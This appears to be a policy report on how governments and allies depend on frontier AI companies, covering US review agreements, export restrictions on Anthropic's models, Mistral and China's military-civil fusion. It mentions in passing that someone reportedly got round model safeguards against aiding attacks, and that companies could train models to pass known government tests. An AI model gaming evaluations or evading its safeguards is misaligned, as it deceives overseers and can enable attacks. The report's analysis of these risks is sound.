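| Measure | What it involves | Legal force, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department agreements | Government testers examine five companies' models before release | Voluntary |
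| Executive order of 2 June | Review up to 30 days before release, with secret tests of hacking ability | Binds agencies, voluntary for companies |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations and a power to block models, with the fewest detailed rules | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Bill |
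| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm to others | Discussion draft |

A voluntary promise can still influence what a company does. The White House has told the companies to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and a company that ignored this would risk its relations with its largest potential customer. But a company can withdraw if keeping its promise becomes expensive. Consumer and AI safety groups made this point in a letter to the Senate that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published in September, arguing that voluntary openness goes only as far as the companies allow. They asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits.

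Secrecy is another weakness. In August, the companies and the administration agreed on a framework for the June reviews, but officials decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access. Campaigners objected in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, since a company could train a model to pass them. Hiding who qualifies is harder to defend, and it could also hurt the Pentagon if it deters smaller companies that might become backup suppliers.

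*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which set the auditor deadline, answers to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton also oversees intelligence agencies that want the newest models, so he both supervises the companies and depends on them.

Early access is most useful to a defence agency as a head start on security approval. If officials could begin that approval in the 30 days before a release, staff might get the model when the public does. Testing can also show what a model refuses and where it fails. But the agency still depends on the company to supply the model.

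### Do states always take control in the end?

Some writers expect this dependence to be resolved in the state's favour. Grogan argues that AI is following the same path as every civilian technology that changed the balance of power. In this account, a government cannot let private companies decide when its armed forces may use such a technology, and it has laws and contracts to stop them. Companies therefore keep their freedom only until it interferes with national security, and Grogan treats the designation of Anthropic as a sign that this has now happened.

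Nuclear technology fits this account, since Congress made it a government monopoly in 1946, but encryption does not. The United States classed strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export in the 1990s, but researchers published the methods, programmers shared the code, and the government dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. Chips don't fit well either, because the Pentagon lost its influence over what the industry made. The phrase "in the end" also makes the claim hard to disprove, since its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as temporary.

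The larger difficulty is that a state can control the use of a technology that it cannot make. Ten days after Trump signed the order that disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models. The department needed only a letter, but it could not have built either model or fixed the weakness that reportedly worried it. One of the models returned to general use with tighter safeguards, which Anthropic's engineers had to supply.

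The power to forbid still gives governments a lot of leverage in negotiations. Officials who can block a company's foreign sales can probably persuade it to drop some of its objections to military work. But if they block sales too often, they reduce the income that pays for the company's next model.

Grogan also predicts a lasting split between commercial AI and government AI whose abilities are kept secret from the public. Claude Gov is a small step in that direction. But the Pentagon has spent 2026 trying to get the same models as everyone else as fast as possible, and a separate government version would risk bringing back the delays it wants to avoid.

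### Allies without a frontier lab

According to a CNAS index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI, and all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. Other countries that depend on a company for frontier AI therefore also depend on that company's government.

Allies saw the risks of dependence in June 2026. On 1 June the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Mythos or Claude Fable 5 to any foreigner, including those living in the United States. Someone had reportedly found a way round the safeguards that stopped the models from helping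 with attacks. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody.

On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the licence rule for Mythos. Foreign customers regained access to Fable on 1 July, after 19 days without it. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight.

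Nineteen days is not long, and this is only one case. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that it may be an aberration, since American labs earn a growing share of their income abroad and will lobby against a repeat. But a contract would not have helped the customers, because Anthropic was obeying the law, and an ally at war could not count on getting its model back in 19 days.

GPS is a good precedent. The US military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

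Copying a frontier lab is harder. Britain has committed £2 billion to expand its public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Its leading AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. DeepMind started in London, but it belongs to the American company Alphabet. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but to get American technology it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. About 70 per cent of the national projects in the CNAS index have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

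Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise most governments not to try. They recommend using two suppliers, preferably one under American and one under Chinese jurisdiction, and storing an open-weight model at home with enough computers to run it. The computers would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapting a model to a national language would cost a few million more. They also recommend that allies negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria and advance warning. This is good advice for a health service, but a NATO defence ministry could hardly use a Chinese company's online service for secret work, so in practice it would be left with American suppliers and the stored model.

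France has a further option because it has Mistral, a Paris company that trains its own language models and publishes the weights of many of them. In January 2026 the French defence ministry announced an agreement that gives its armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models, running on French infrastructure. Neither the US government nor an American company enforcing its usage policy can take them away. But if the CNAS ranking is right, none of Mistral's models is among the top fifty, so French officers may be giving up some capability for this security. France also still needs American hardware. Hewlett Packard Enterprise helped supply the ministry's classified AI supercomputer.

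### How China ties its companies to its army

China's government has tried to prevent the kind of refusal the Pentagon met from Anthropic. Its policy of military-civil fusion, which President Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the 2010s, is meant to let the armed forces draw on civilian research and industry, and vice versa. Xi has led the Communist Party commission in charge of it since 2017. Private companies can bid for military contracts, universities run joint laboratories with arms makers, and state investment funds back technology with both civilian and military uses. The party has committees inside many private firms. A 2017 law also requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work.

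A Chinese AI company that published a list of forbidden military uses would therefore be in a much weaker position than Anthropic, which could sue and win at least one of its cases. The laws do not show how often the state compels anyone, and ordinary contracts may account for most of the cooperation. The army may not need the companies' help, since anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek's models. Reuters found a dozen Chinese military tenders from 2025 that mentioned those models.

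Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, frontier models still come from companies. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek train them, mainly for civilian customers, as American companies do. The Chinese government has more power than the American government over how its companies' models are used, but it depends on those companies for new models, and on a supply of chips that the United States has been restricting since 2022.

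The table compares the options on the four questions that define dependence.

| Option | Is there a substitute? | How hard is it to switch? | Can the supplier stop or change the service? | Can the agency inspect the product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Yes, if a second model is approved and tested for the same task | Much quicker if the spare is already running | Yes, but the agency can move | No better than with one supplier |
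| Open-weight models | Yes, though usually a weaker one | Fairly easy once the agency has the computers | Not the copy it holds, but the maker may not publish another | Better, though hidden flaws are hard to find |
| Public data systems, computers and experts | Only for the parts the government builds | Easier later, after high initial costs | Not the public parts | Yes for its own systems, and experts can test the rest |
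| Legal compulsion | No | No easier | The law may keep an existing product available, but cannot ensure a good successor | Only if the law requires disclosure |
| Early access and testing | No | Slightly quicker, if approval starts before release | Yes | Partly |
| Guaranteed access for allies | No | Easier if there is advance warning | Yes, and the supplier's government may break its promise | No better |
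| A domestic lab | Yes, if its models are good enough | Months or more, as with any new model | Yes, but a foreign government has less say | Only if the contract or published weights allow it |
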